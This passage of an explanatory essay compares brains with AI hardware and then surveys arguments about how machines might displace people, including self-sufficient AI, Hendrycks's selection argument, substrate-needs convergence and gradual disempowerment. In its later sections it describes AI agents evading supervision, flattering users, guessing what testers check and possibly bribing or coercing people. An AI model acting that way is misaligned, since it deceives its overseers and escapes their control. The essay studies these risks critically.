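However, a brain does far more in parallel. It has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons influence one another. If each signal arriving at a synapse counts as one operation, then:

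brain's operations per second = number of synapses × average firing rate

By this estimate, the brain does 70 trillion to 700 trillion operations a second. An H100 chip can do about 1,000 trillion simple operations a second, which is 1.4 to 14 times as many as a brain, rather than nine million times as many. The comparison is crude, because a synapse does more than multiply two numbers, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously.

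Electronic signals also travel faster. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time. A computer the size of a small country could therefore exchange signals between its parts as quickly as a brain does, which supports Rees's point about size. But a signal would take 100,000 years to cross the galaxy-sized computer Schneider imagines, so its parts could hardly think as one mind.

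### Energy

Rees is right that energy limits brains. Laughlin (2013), in *The influence of metabolic energy on neural computation*, says that energy supply and heat loss ultimately limit processing power, and that neurons are severely limited by them. *Information Thermodynamics* reports that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so one with twice as many neurons would need another 20 watts, or roughly 410 kilocalories a day, which is about one extra meal. That would have been a serious burden for our ancestors but isn't for most people today, so we aren't close to a hard limit from food alone. The size of a baby's head at birth may limit brain size more.

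Computers need power and cooling too, and an H100 GPU uses up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Whether it uses this energy more efficiently than a brain depends on what one measures.

| What one counts | Human brain | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts for one H100 |
| Energy per word | About 6 joules | Less, if one chip serves many users at once |
| Operations per joule | 3.5 to 35 trillion | About 1.4 trillion for an H100, more for some chips that use less precise numbers |
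| Energy for learning | About 22 megawatt-hours for 25 years of life, counting the whole body | About the same for a model with 10 billion parameters, far more for the largest |

The figure of 6 joules per word comes from dividing the brain's power by a speaking rate of 200 words a minute. Some of that power goes to sight, hearing and regulating the body, but Olin-Ammentorp includes it because a person can't switch those functions off while speaking.

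The AI figure depends on batching, which means that a chip answers many users together. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory whether it serves one user or a hundred. Olin-Ammentorp gives a simple formula for the energy it uses per piece of text:

energy per piece = m + k ÷ b

A computer that runs a model for b users at once, which is called batching, uses k/b + m joules per user, where k is the energy for fetching the parameters and m is the extra energy for each user. If k were 50 joules and m were 0.5, a single user would require 50.5 joules, but a hundred users would require only 1 joule each. A robot working alone on the Moon would have no other users to divide the fetching energy among, whereas brains are efficient without batching.

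*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives brains a much bigger lead, with roughly 30 to 3,000 times as many operations per joule, mainly because its estimate of the brain's operations is higher than Olin-Ammentorp's. Nobody knows what should count as one operation in a neuron, so energy per word is probably the more useful comparison where people and machines do the same task.

Imitating the brain in detail takes far more energy. *AHaH Computing* estimated that simulating a human cortex in real time on the computers of the early 2010s would take over 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Language models use much less power because they don't simulate individual neurons.

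Training the largest models takes billions of watt-hours. One billion watt-hours would keep about 46 people alive to the age of 25. But each person has to learn from the beginning, whereas a trained model can run in any number of copies. If a model took one billion watt-hours to train and ran in more than 46 copies, its training would use less energy per copy than a person uses by the age of 25.

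### The Landauer limit

Physics also sets a minimum energy for some steps in computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit must release heat. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. This reduces two possible states to one, so the entropy of the memory falls, and the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much:

minimum heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

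Here k is the Boltzmann constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At 27°C, or 300 kelvin, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules because they leave out the factor ln 2, but their other estimates are uncertain enough that the difference hardly matters.

A real transistor needs about 10⁻¹⁷ joules to switch, according to *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021), which is thousands of times the limit. Part of the reason is speed. *Thermodynamics of Computation for CMOS NAND Gate* (2023) explains that a device can reach the limit only by working infinitely slowly. Some devices can't reach it even then. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) describes an experiment that counted single electrons in silicon memory cells. The cells used more energy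 than the limit however slowly they erased a bit, because they couldn't start in thermal equilibrium with their surroundings.

It is less clear how close brains come to the Landauer limit. *Brain activity and cognition* cites measurements in blowflies, which spend about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules on each bit of visual information, about 17 million times the limit. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* puts the limit for a whole human brain at 2.37 watts. The brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, so on this estimate it would be 79 per cent efficient.

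That estimate is hard to believe. For the brain's minimum power to be 2.37 watts, it would have to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second, or at least 800,000 at every synapse, yet on average less than one signal a second arrives at a synapse. The paper calls its figure a rough reference, and brains are probably millions of times above the limit.

Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary digital chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100 before they stop improving, with a plausible range of 40 to 1,000. At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, a 200-fold gain would take until about 2044. Chips would then do 8 to 80 times as many operations per joule as a brain by Olin-Ammentorp's count, but they might still do far fewer than a brain by the count in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*.

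The Landauer limit doesn't favour silicon over carbon, because it depends only on temperature. Machines could lower it by running at temperatures that would freeze cells, but this would matter little while chips use thousands of times the minimum energy. Machines could also avoid the limit through reversible computing. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes how a computer can keep enough information to work backwards from its outputs to its inputs, so it doesn't have to erase anything. This is very hard to do in ordinary digital chips.

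### Copying and sharing

Averaging works because every copy of a model has the same layout. Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.50 in two copies. Training on one copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and training on the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is an increase of 0.01, so both copies set the connection to 0.51, and each copy learns from data that only the other processed.

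The connections in two human brains don't match, so people can't share knowledge by averaging them and have to explain it instead. Speech carries only about ten bits a second. At that rate, sending a model with 10 billion parameters of 8 bits each would take about 250 years, while a fast network connection could send it in eight seconds. This comparison slightly understates how well people share knowledge, because a listener who already knows most of a subject needs only the new part.

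In a Korean critique of Hinton, 최 objects that chatbots don't learn this way while people use them. Developers do almost all the training before release, and a chatbot that seems to remember a conversation is working from stored text. 최 also points out that two copies often produce slightly different results because their hardware handles arithmetic differently, and that lessons from different users may conflict.

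최 is right about current products. Hinton has compared digital minds to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns, but chatbots in use don't share learning this way. The objection is weaker for training, where thousands of chips already pool what they learn from different data. Small differences in their arithmetic do little harm because the chips keep returning to a shared set of weights.

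Hinton traces exact copying to digital design in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital computers need precise manufacturing and a lot of energy, but the same program runs on any of them. Analogue chips could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of their own circuits. However, *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that manufacturing makes every such chip slightly different, so a network that adapts to one chip won't work properly on another. What the network has learned is lost when its chip fails, so silicon built to be as efficient as a brain might also be as mortal.

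A copy also needs a computer to run on. The brain stores an estimated 59 to 590 terabytes in its synapses, at least 200 times the memory of any single AI chip that Olin-Ammentorp surveyed, though operators can link many chips. If chips are scarce, a company may have a thousand backups of a model but no chips available to run them.

The ability to modify a mind is less useful if nobody understands how that mind works, and Schneider describes advanced AI as inscrutable. Developers mostly change a model by training it further and testing the result, but they can try many versions and discard the failures, which nobody can do with people.

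### Lifetimes, radiation, cold and vacuum

Ho and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at about five years, partly because newer chips make it obsolete. People live about 73 years on average, and most of their neurons last as long as they do. But chips can last much longer than five years, as the computers on Voyager 1 have worked in space for more than 45 years.

Loeb's claim that AI could outlast the stars makes more sense for programs than for the hardware they run on, because programs can move to new machines. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years. A program that needed new chips every five years would have to move about a billion times to outlast the Sun, and a working factory would have to supply the chips each time. Loeb gives no figures to show how this could continue.

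Chips tolerate space much better than people do, but some other organisms are also very tough. The table gives radiation in grays, which measure the energy absorbed per kilogram of material.

| Condition | People | Chips | Hardy organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 4 to 5 grays kill about half of those who get no treatment | Ordinary chips often fail after 50 to a few hundred grays; specially hardened ones can survive 1,000 to 10,000 | The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives about 5,000 |
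| Cold | Need a warm body at all times | Makers usually guarantee chips down to 0 or −40°C; special designs work far below that | Dried-out tardigrades, tiny eight-legged animals, survive close to absolute zero |
| Vacuum | Lose consciousness in about 15 seconds | Work, but have no air to cool them | Some dried-out tardigrades survived ten days in orbit |

Tardigrades survive in a vacuum by shutting down, whereas a chip can keep working there if it can get rid of its heat. An H100 at 70°C would need a radiator of about one square metre. Ionizing radiation can flip bits without destroying the chip, so spacecraft computers need error correction and often use older, slower designs.

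Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* that electronic minds would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere. They add that such minds might prefer zero gravity for building very large structures. This is the most convincing part of the case for silicon, because keeping people alive in space takes air, water, food and warmth. However, Ellery expects mining and manufacturing to be difficult in almost no gravity.

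### What cells do better

A brain grows from a single cell, at body temperature, out of ordinary food. Six elements, mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, make up about 99 per cent of the body's mass. Chipmakers must melt silicon at over 1,400°C and depend on a worldwide industry for their equipment.

Cells also repair themselves as they work, replacing worn proteins and mending broken DNA. *AHaH Computing* describes living systems as seemingly fragile but continuously repairing themselves, using a constant supply of energy. A chip can switch to spare circuits if its designers included some, but it can't build new ones. Biological repair has limits too, since the brain barely replaces lost neurons and people age.

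Brains are also better at learning while in use. A person can use a new fact at once and keep it for years, without a separate training phase. Changing only the relevant connections seems to help brains do this, whereas developers usually train a language model by adjusting all its parameters on enormous amounts of data.

Construction and repair matter more than speed for an industry that has to reproduce itself. A bacterium can copy all its own machinery, but no robot can make any of its own chips. A slow processor that the industry can make itself may be more useful than a fast one it can't replace.

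### Do the differences belong to the elements?

Few of silicon's advantages come from silicon itself. Electronic signals are fast because electric fields move quickly through wires, whereas neurons rely on charged atoms and molecules that move through water. Electronics can also be made from carbon. In 2019 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a working processor with carbon nanotube transistors. Exact copying depends on storing information as discrete symbols, which cells have done with DNA for billions of years.

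Carbon's advantage in growth and repair may come from the chemistry of the element itself. Carbon atoms form long, varied chains that cells can build and take apart in water at ordinary temperatures. Silicon binds so strongly to oxygen that most of it ends up in rock. Schneider similarly writes that carbon seems chemically better suited to complex life. On the Moon, however, silicon is plentiful and carbon makes up about one part in 10,000 of the soil, so silicon has the advantage for anything built from local materials.

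Schneider, in *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, describes how the company Cortical Labs already combines silicon and carbon by growing living human neurons on silicon chips. The chip stimulates the neurons and reads their activity, and the neurons learn from the feedback. One of these systems is much simpler than a mouse brain. Living neurons might bring some of the brain's efficiency, but they need nutrients and warmth, and nobody can back up what they have learned.

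Engineered biology would make the distinction between silicon and carbon even less clear. Schneider prefers the word "postbiological" to "artificial" because a biological brain could become superintelligent through enhancement, and a computer could be built entirely from biological materials. If either replaced us, our successors would be carbon-based, like Čapek's robots. A more accurate question is therefore whether engineered minds would outcompete evolved ones, whatever they are made of.

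### Mental and physical work in late 2026

As of late 2026, AI systems rival people in many kinds of mental work, including, according to Schneider, language, reasoning, creativity and persuasion. In December, the neuroscientist Fleming wrote of "staggering advances in mathematics" over the previous few weeks (*Unconscious by default?*, 2026). Hinton told a conference in April that AI could already do call-centre jobs as well as people, according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026). Machines are much further behind in physical work, and even UBTECH's robot factory still needs people for much of its precision assembly.

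This gap partly reflects the strengths of the hardware. A data centre doing mental work can serve thousands of people at once, has plenty of power and cooling, and can often retry a failed answer. A robot has to react in time to unexpected events, carry its own power or stay plugged in, and avoid breaking what it touches. Physical work therefore favours low power use, quick learning and self-repair, and brains and bodies are still better at these.

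Robots could also benefit from copying, because a skill that one robot learns can be copied to every robot of the same design. Robots may therefore catch up quickly once they start to learn well. But a self-sustaining industry needs a lot of physical work, so progress in mathematics or conversation is weak evidence of how soon machines could manage without people.

### Does intelligence need living matter?

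If intelligence required living cells, silicon machines could never take over from us in any interesting sense. *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), a post by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel on The Splintered Mind, describes arguments of this kind, whose proponents pick a property that ordinary computers lack and claim that consciousness requires it. Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests a kind of metabolism that involves the spontaneous motion of molecules, and Anil Seth suggests autopoiesis, in which a system continuously regenerates its own material parts.

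Arguments against machine consciousness leave open what machines can do. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue that intelligence alone is not enough for subjective experience, which would allow a machine to be highly intelligent without feeling anything. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, links consciousness to life rather than to computation. If he is right, machine successors might have no experiences but could still do industrial work such as making steel.

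The argument can't show that intelligence in general needs living matter, even as a claim about ability. An organism has to notice what matters and cope with surprises to stay alive, whereas a program has nothing at stake. This might help explain why robots struggle in unfamiliar surroundings, but existing systems already do many things that, as Fleming says, people firmly associated with the human mind only a few years ago. Hinton likewise concludes in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that "intelligence isn't just biological". He also believes that current AI is conscious, which is much more controversial, but the point about ability doesn't depend on it.

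It would make little difference to whether these systems could replace carbon-based life if they only imitated intelligence, as a critic might argue. A system that can find and fix a fault in a furnace gets the furnace working again, even if it is only imitating an engineer.

Self-replicating machines would also weaken the autopoiesis argument. A factory that keeps remaking its own parts does much of what Seth thinks ordinary computers cannot do. It would still lack the kind of metabolism Godfrey-Smith describes, since solar panels and motors don't involve the right kind of molecular motion. But Schwitzgebel notes that Godfrey-Smith offers little positive argument that consciousness requires such a metabolism.

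### Does better mean that machines will replace us?

Even if machines become better than people at nearly everything, they may not replace us on Earth. Olin-Ammentorp points out that aeroplanes carry hundreds of people faster than any bird can fly, yet for a long time they couldn't replace carrier pigeons for delivering small parcels. Wild birds have also survived, since aeroplanes don't compete with them for food. Working horses did much worse when engines arrived, because people had kept them for work that engines could do more cheaply. We can't tell from performance alone which of these cases humans would resemble.

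Rees's argument about space could even count against replacement. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so machines could find far more energy elsewhere. In *Curtains For Us All?*, Rees expects the post-human era to begin among settlers on Mars who modify themselves, and probably not on Earth, so people here might carry on much as before. But machines that prefer space could still want the Earth, particularly at first, when all the factories would be here.

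Rees and Livio also argue that electronic minds need not be aggressive or expansionist, because natural selection would not shape them, and that they might live quietly for a billion years. Loeb, by contrast, calls AI systems the ultimate winners of Darwin's survival of the fittest. Which view is closer to the truth depends on whether the machines evolve as they reproduce. If they evolve, those that spread fastest will eventually outnumber the quiet ones. If every copy stays the same, their behaviour will depend much more on the goals they started with.

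Hinton, who makes some of the strongest claims about digital minds, said at the April conference that we don't know whether we can coexist with superintelligent AI. He said there are very few examples of far more intelligent things allowing less intelligent ones to have freedom. He also said that people still have a lot of control over how they build such AI.

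## How could machines come to displace people?

People control AI partly because it depends on them to keep it running. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) asks when this dependence could end. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and published the essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the robots, mines, factories and power plants the AI systems would need.

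### When could machines manage without people?

Whether machines could replace people depends more on self-sufficiency than on whether any single machine can copy itself, since an industry can last as long as its machines together replace whatever wears out. Cotra points out that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. They could still take power earlier and rely on people for some of the physical work.

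Machines would have to be in place, as well as capable, before they could manage without people. If people were still maintaining the power grid by hand when they died, even a very capable AI system might not build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to. She thinks AI could become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not will within ten.

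The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that AI will stop needing humans within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours, particularly their hands, and that they break down too often. A person can work for decades, but nobody will buy a robot whose elbow motor fails every week. He also notes that simple delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years earlier are still not common.

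Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs, with a person nearby to do the rest, because this costs less than a humanoid that can do everything. The remaining tasks would be scattered around the world, with one person needed at a mine in Chile and another to crawl under a floor and connect a cable. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and thinks robots could reduce this to thousands. Lee doubts thousands would be enough. The number matters because AI systems might bribe or coerce a few thousand people, but hardly tens of millions.

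Much of what people in the chip industry know isn't written down. Lee suggests that if they all disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for a chip plant than for the thousands of small suppliers whose work is less profitable to automate. For those suppliers, her argument relies on general-purpose robots, which nobody has yet made reliable.

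Both forecasts are personal judgements, and the factories of 2026 fit Lee's better in the short run. He is on less certain ground in expecting 100 million or more robots within 10 to 20 years of a good prototype. Denain and Rivière estimate that a shortage of precision reducers, the compact gears in robot joints, limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. At that rate, making 100 million would take 200 years, but if capacity doubled every year, it would take about eight. It is harder to predict when robots will become good enough to justify such growth.

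In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that an industry could pass as machines improve.

| Threshold | What would happen if people stopped working in the industry |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output would fall, perhaps drastically, but the machines would still produce something |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than if the machines stopped |
| Supremacy | Output would rise |

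Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors greatly increase the harvest but can't bring it in by themselves. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program. Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy and could reach supremacy about three years after that. Making chips and power plants would take longer, because it requires a large number of robots.

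An industry that had just reached adequacy could survive without people but would still produce much more with them, so neither humans nor machines would have an economic reason to displace them. Such a reason appears only near supremacy, when feeding and accommodating human workers costs more than their work is worth.

### The evolutionary argument

Some writers think machines would displace people even if nobody, including the machines, wanted it. Their argument has five premises:

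1. Machines differ from one another.
2. New machines inherit many of their features from earlier ones.
3. Some of these features help machines spread.
4. Some features that help machines spread harm people or other organisms.
5. Nobody can hold the harmful machines back indefinitely.

Self-replicating machines would undergo natural selection if they varied, passed their variations on to their copies, and spread at different rates because of those variations. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out these standard conditions in 1970. By themselves they imply only that the population of machines will change. If that change also harms people and nobody can stop it, harmful machines will eventually predominate, whatever their designers intended.

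The best-known version of this argument is in Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He applies it to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, so it doesn't depend on machines that build machines. Companies adapt their agents to different jobs, which produces variation. Developers reuse old code and data and imitate successful rivals, which provides inheritance. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, which changed from simple page viewers into today's complicated programs without ever reproducing themselves, as users abandoned some and developers copied others.

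In his main example, some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only not to get caught. The less scrupulous agents have more options, so they tend to make more money, and other companies copy them. A simple formula shows how fast they could take over:

odds after n generations = starting odds × (relative rate of copying)ⁿ

Suppose 1 agent in 100 is unscrupulous and companies copy such agents 10 per cent more often than the others. Unscrupulous agents will make up half of all agents after about 48 generations, or four years if a generation lasts a month. But if fines and lost customers lead companies to copy them 10 per cent less often, their share will fall below 1 in 10,000 after 44 generations. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold in both cases, so we can't use them to predict which will happen.

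Hendrycks expects the first because competition rewards results and gradually weakens supervision. In his story, people check an agent's work carefully at first, stop checking after a year without mistakes, and then give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose to their competitors. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, warns that AI systems could become part of society in ways that people can't undo.

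Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. He says a lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so is much of the AI that takes over people's jobs. The definition is consistent, but it covers so much ordinary technology, including dishwashers, that a world full of selfish machines might be quite pleasant to live in. The important question is how many of them also deceive people or resist control, and we can't infer that from selection for usefulness in general.

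*The Next Evolution* applies the argument to hardware, in the form of self-replicating machines that can evolve, or evo-replicators. An invasive plant or insect can devastate an island even though it shares its basic chemistry with the species already there. Evo-replicators would have no ancestry in common with us, and Taylor and Dorin call them "alien species in the very strongest sense". If they also evolved much faster than organisms, they could form their own ecosystem and take over ours. Evolution might eventually give them goals as well, since natural selection is how animals came to act on their own behalf. This is a reasonable warning against building such machines, but nobody has yet built one that could survive outside a laboratory.

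### Do machines need a different world?

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen's argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, is about the side effects of AI rather than what an AI system is trying to do, the usual concern of researchers who study AI risk. It concerns the parts of a self-sufficient machine system, all of which wear out and need replacing.

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen explains that machine parts affect their surroundings in countless ways that nobody tracks. If one of these effects helps more parts of the same kind survive or get made, those parts become more common. Suppose one type of pump leaks a chemical that protects nearby metal from rust. Machines next to these pumps last longer, so after many rounds of replacement there are more such pumps, even if the chemical kills plants and no machine intended to release it.

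Machines and organisms also need different conditions. Ellen's example is that chipmaking requires temperatures above 1,400°C and computers run best when very cold, while our bodies need something close to room temperature. He concludes that the machines' effects on the Earth would gradually make it suitable for them and unsuitable for us. He reports Landry's estimate that this would take less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, says the only safe course is therefore not to build such AI.

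The temperature example is weak, because a furnace keeps its heat inside and people already work in the same buildings as chip-making furnaces. The greater worry is that machines might benefit from changes to the environment everywhere. Drier air with less oxygen would reduce rust, and land covered with solar panels can't grow much food. The 500-year estimate is also hard to assess. Ellen says machines might evolve faster than organisms did, partly because factories can make new parts in days or months and machines can reuse existing software, but he doesn't calculate a number from this.

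Most of the dispute is about whether any system could have enough control to hold back these evolutionary pressures. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the theory, assumes that none could but doesn't try to prove it. Participants on both sides of a discussion of the summary agree that the theory depends on this premise. Critics reply that engineers already run complicated systems with very few failures by adding backups and spare capacity, and that more intelligent machines should do it better.

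A defender of the theory responds by citing the Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, despite the inspections meant to prevent it. He argues that any model used for control is simpler than the world, and that a system that keeps learning keeps creating situations its safeguards don't cover. But the day after the accident, American regulators grounded the planes with that kind of panel, and airlines inspected them. The case shows that control sometimes fails. For the theory to be right, failures would have to build up faster than anyone can correct them, for centuries, and this example is evidence against that.

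*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* considers keeping machines and organisms apart, but argues that the barrier would have to be perfect forever, because a single hole would let through machines that could multiply. A small yearly risk does add up. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a breach each year means a 39 per cent chance of at least one in 500 years, though a 1 in a million chance means only 0.05 per cent. Even if a breach happened, it would be fatal only if the machines that got through multiplied faster than anyone could destroy them. Most species that people have accidentally carried to new places did not multiply that fast.

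### Could exact copying prevent evolution?

Machines that copied themselves perfectly would not evolve, because selection needs variation to act on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this from software. It describes language models that reproduce with inherited variation, and selection made them better at copying themselves. Most of the mutations were lethal, mainly because they fell in the program's code. Once a lineage could copy itself perfectly, it stopped evolving. These replicators resemble viruses in that their surroundings ran the programs and provided the training, much as a cell provides the machinery a virus needs.

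Error-correcting codes can protect a file for an extremely long time. A commenter on Ellen's post adds that a large population of identical AI systems could keep checking one another's software and switch off any copy that had changed. Ellen replies that such checks catch errors in single bits but not ambiguous faults, such as a false belief learned by a model or an unexpected interaction between two factories. Checks also select for faults they can't detect, because they remove the others.

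Ellen is right that a checksum can't show whether a true copy is behaving well in new circumstances. This matters because most variation in AI comes from training and redesign, and companies deliberately change their models several times a year. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models inheritance in which offspring receive improvements that their parents learned. Animals can't genetically pass on most of what they learn, but an AI system can pass on everything. People who wanted to stop AI from evolving would therefore have to stop it from improving, and their competitors might not do the same.

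A single AI system with no competitors could more easily keep its design from changing. Its parts might still compete with one another, as cancer cells compete with the rest of the body. Our bodies usually keep tens of trillions of cells cooperating for decades, so selection among parts can be held in check for a long time. But when cancer kills a person, the cancer usually dies too, and the species survives. If internal competition destroyed the only machine system, there would be no other to replace it.

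### Do people still do the selecting?

At present, people decide which AI systems spread. Developers train models to meet particular objectives, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes this training as the most noticeable selection pressure on today's strongest systems. Customers then choose among the trained models. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will also decide, at least at first, which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow.

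*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that we needn't fear that AI will want to enslave or exterminate us. Animals evolved a drive to dominate because they had to compete for food and territory, whereas people select AI for being useful. This should make AI submissive, even slavishly eager to please its users. Breeders similarly turned a predator into the dog, which mostly does as it is told.

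An AI system that flatters people into worse decisions is an example of what Hendrycks fears. He points out that seeming useful helps a product spread just as being useful does. Customers who can't tell the difference will sometimes choose a product that only seems useful, and telling the difference will get harder as AI does work that few people understand. Dog breeders had an easier task, because a dog can't guess what the breeder is testing for, whereas an AI system might.

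Customers also choose what is good for them, which may be bad for everyone else. For example, a company may buy an AI system because it finds legal loopholes. Selection by people therefore protects humanity somewhat from machines that turn on their owners, but much less from machines that serve their owners at others' expense. Even this protection weakens if AI systems start to choose and buy other AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that competing or cooperating with other adapting agents could put stronger selection pressure on AI.

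### Replicators that depend on people

Designers can also make machines that cannot replicate without help. If the machines need vitamin parts from outside, as Chirikjian recommends, people can stop them by stopping the deliveries. Imports meant only to save money, which the NASA team considered for its lunar factory, would have the same effect. People can also stop a machine that receives each step of its work from an outside computer by cutting off the signal.

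The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, first drafted safety guidelines for replicating machines in 1999. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines also discourage the use of evolution and recommend that a replicator encrypt its building instructions so that any copying error scrambles them completely. Every mutation in the instructions would then be lethal, so the replicators could not evolve by natural selection. In 2017 the Asilomar AI Principles, which many AI researchers signed, called for strict controls on AI designed to improve or replicate itself rapidly.

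Biologists have tested this kind of dependence in bacteria. In 2015 a group led by Farren Isaacs at Yale University altered *E. coli* to need an amino acid that doesn't occur in nature. The researchers grew about 100 billion cells of their safest strains and found none that could live without it. Bacteria that need an ordinary nutrient are harder to contain, because they can often find it in their surroundings. A replicator that needs microchips should be more like the Yale bacteria, since no small accidental change could enable it to make its own chips.

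Such safeguards work much better against accidents than against deliberate changes. An engineer, or a sufficiently capable AI system, could design the missing chip plant or decrypt the instructions. Companies also have a strong commercial motive to remove the restriction, because they would expand faster than competitors that kept it. The safeguards therefore need the support of laws and inspections, at least until nobody can profit from breaking them.

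### How people could lose influence without a fight

Machines might displace people without evolving or using violence. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, whom they can't ignore for long. If AI can fill all these roles more cheaply, the institutions will have less reason to give people what they want.

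Machines could displace people without any AI system disobeying anyone. A manager replaces staff with AI because competitors have done so, and a government automates its offices to save money. As wages shrink, companies earn more by selling to other companies and to the machines' owners, and governments rely more on taxing AI firms. Strikes no longer stop production, and an automated police force won't refuse to fire on a crowd. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which influences what they ask their governments for. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually be unable to get even what they need to survive.

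They compare this to countries that live on oil. A government that gets most of its money from oil depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. Political scientists have found that such countries tend to be less democratic. Norway's government has stayed accountable, probably because the country had strong democratic institutions before it found oil in the 1960s. Governments in many democracies also treat pensioners generously, even though most of them no longer work, because they vote. But pensioners also own property, and younger voters expect to need pensions themselves. A fully automated economy would have no workers with similar reasons to support people who don't work.

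Machines have hardly begun to displace people. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, AI models have matched or beaten human experts on a large benchmark of realistic office tasks, but their effect on the economy is still muted. This fits Lee's view that people can stay employed for a long time because machines can't yet do the last few per cent of their jobs. This evidence doesn't show what will happen once machines can do that part too.

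### Would people still have work and property?

Economists have a standard reason to expect that people will keep some paid work even if machines are better at everything. David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, from 1817, says that two parties gain from trade when each does the work for which it gives up the least other output. The economist Noah Smith applied this to AI in 2024, arguing that computing power is limited, so it will go to its most valuable uses and leave other work for people.

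Suppose a company can use an hour on a powerful computer to produce either $1,000 worth of drug research or a set of accounts worth $200. A person needs ten hours to do the accounts. The computer is far faster, but using it for the accounts would mean losing $1,000 of research, so the company hires the person for up to $20 an hour.

Smith's argument works only while computers are scarce. If there are so many that an extra hour costs $5 and there is no research for them to do instead, a computer will do the accounts for $5, and a person who needs ten hours for the same work can earn at most 50 cents an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that a person is worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may not pay for food. Machines that build more machines would end the scarcity. A humanoid robot bought for the $30,000 that Binder assumes and run continuously for five years would cost about 70 cents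 an hour before power and repairs. If it could do anything a person can do, few people could earn much more than that, except where customers wanted a human being.

Machines displaced working horses in the United States, which had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote. If machines belong to people, so does the income they produce, and someone with no job could live very well on a small share of an enormously productive economy.

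Total wages might even rise for a while. In the most extreme of several scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, labour's share of income in the United States falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030, while economic growth reaches 15 per cent a year. At that rate, growth would make up for labour's smaller share in about two years, and total wages would then keep rising. But nearly one in five people who do mental work would be unemployed, so the gains would go to others.

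The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth, so most people could not live on what they own now. Governments could give everyone shares or an income, but they would have to choose to do so when citizens had less power to insist on it.

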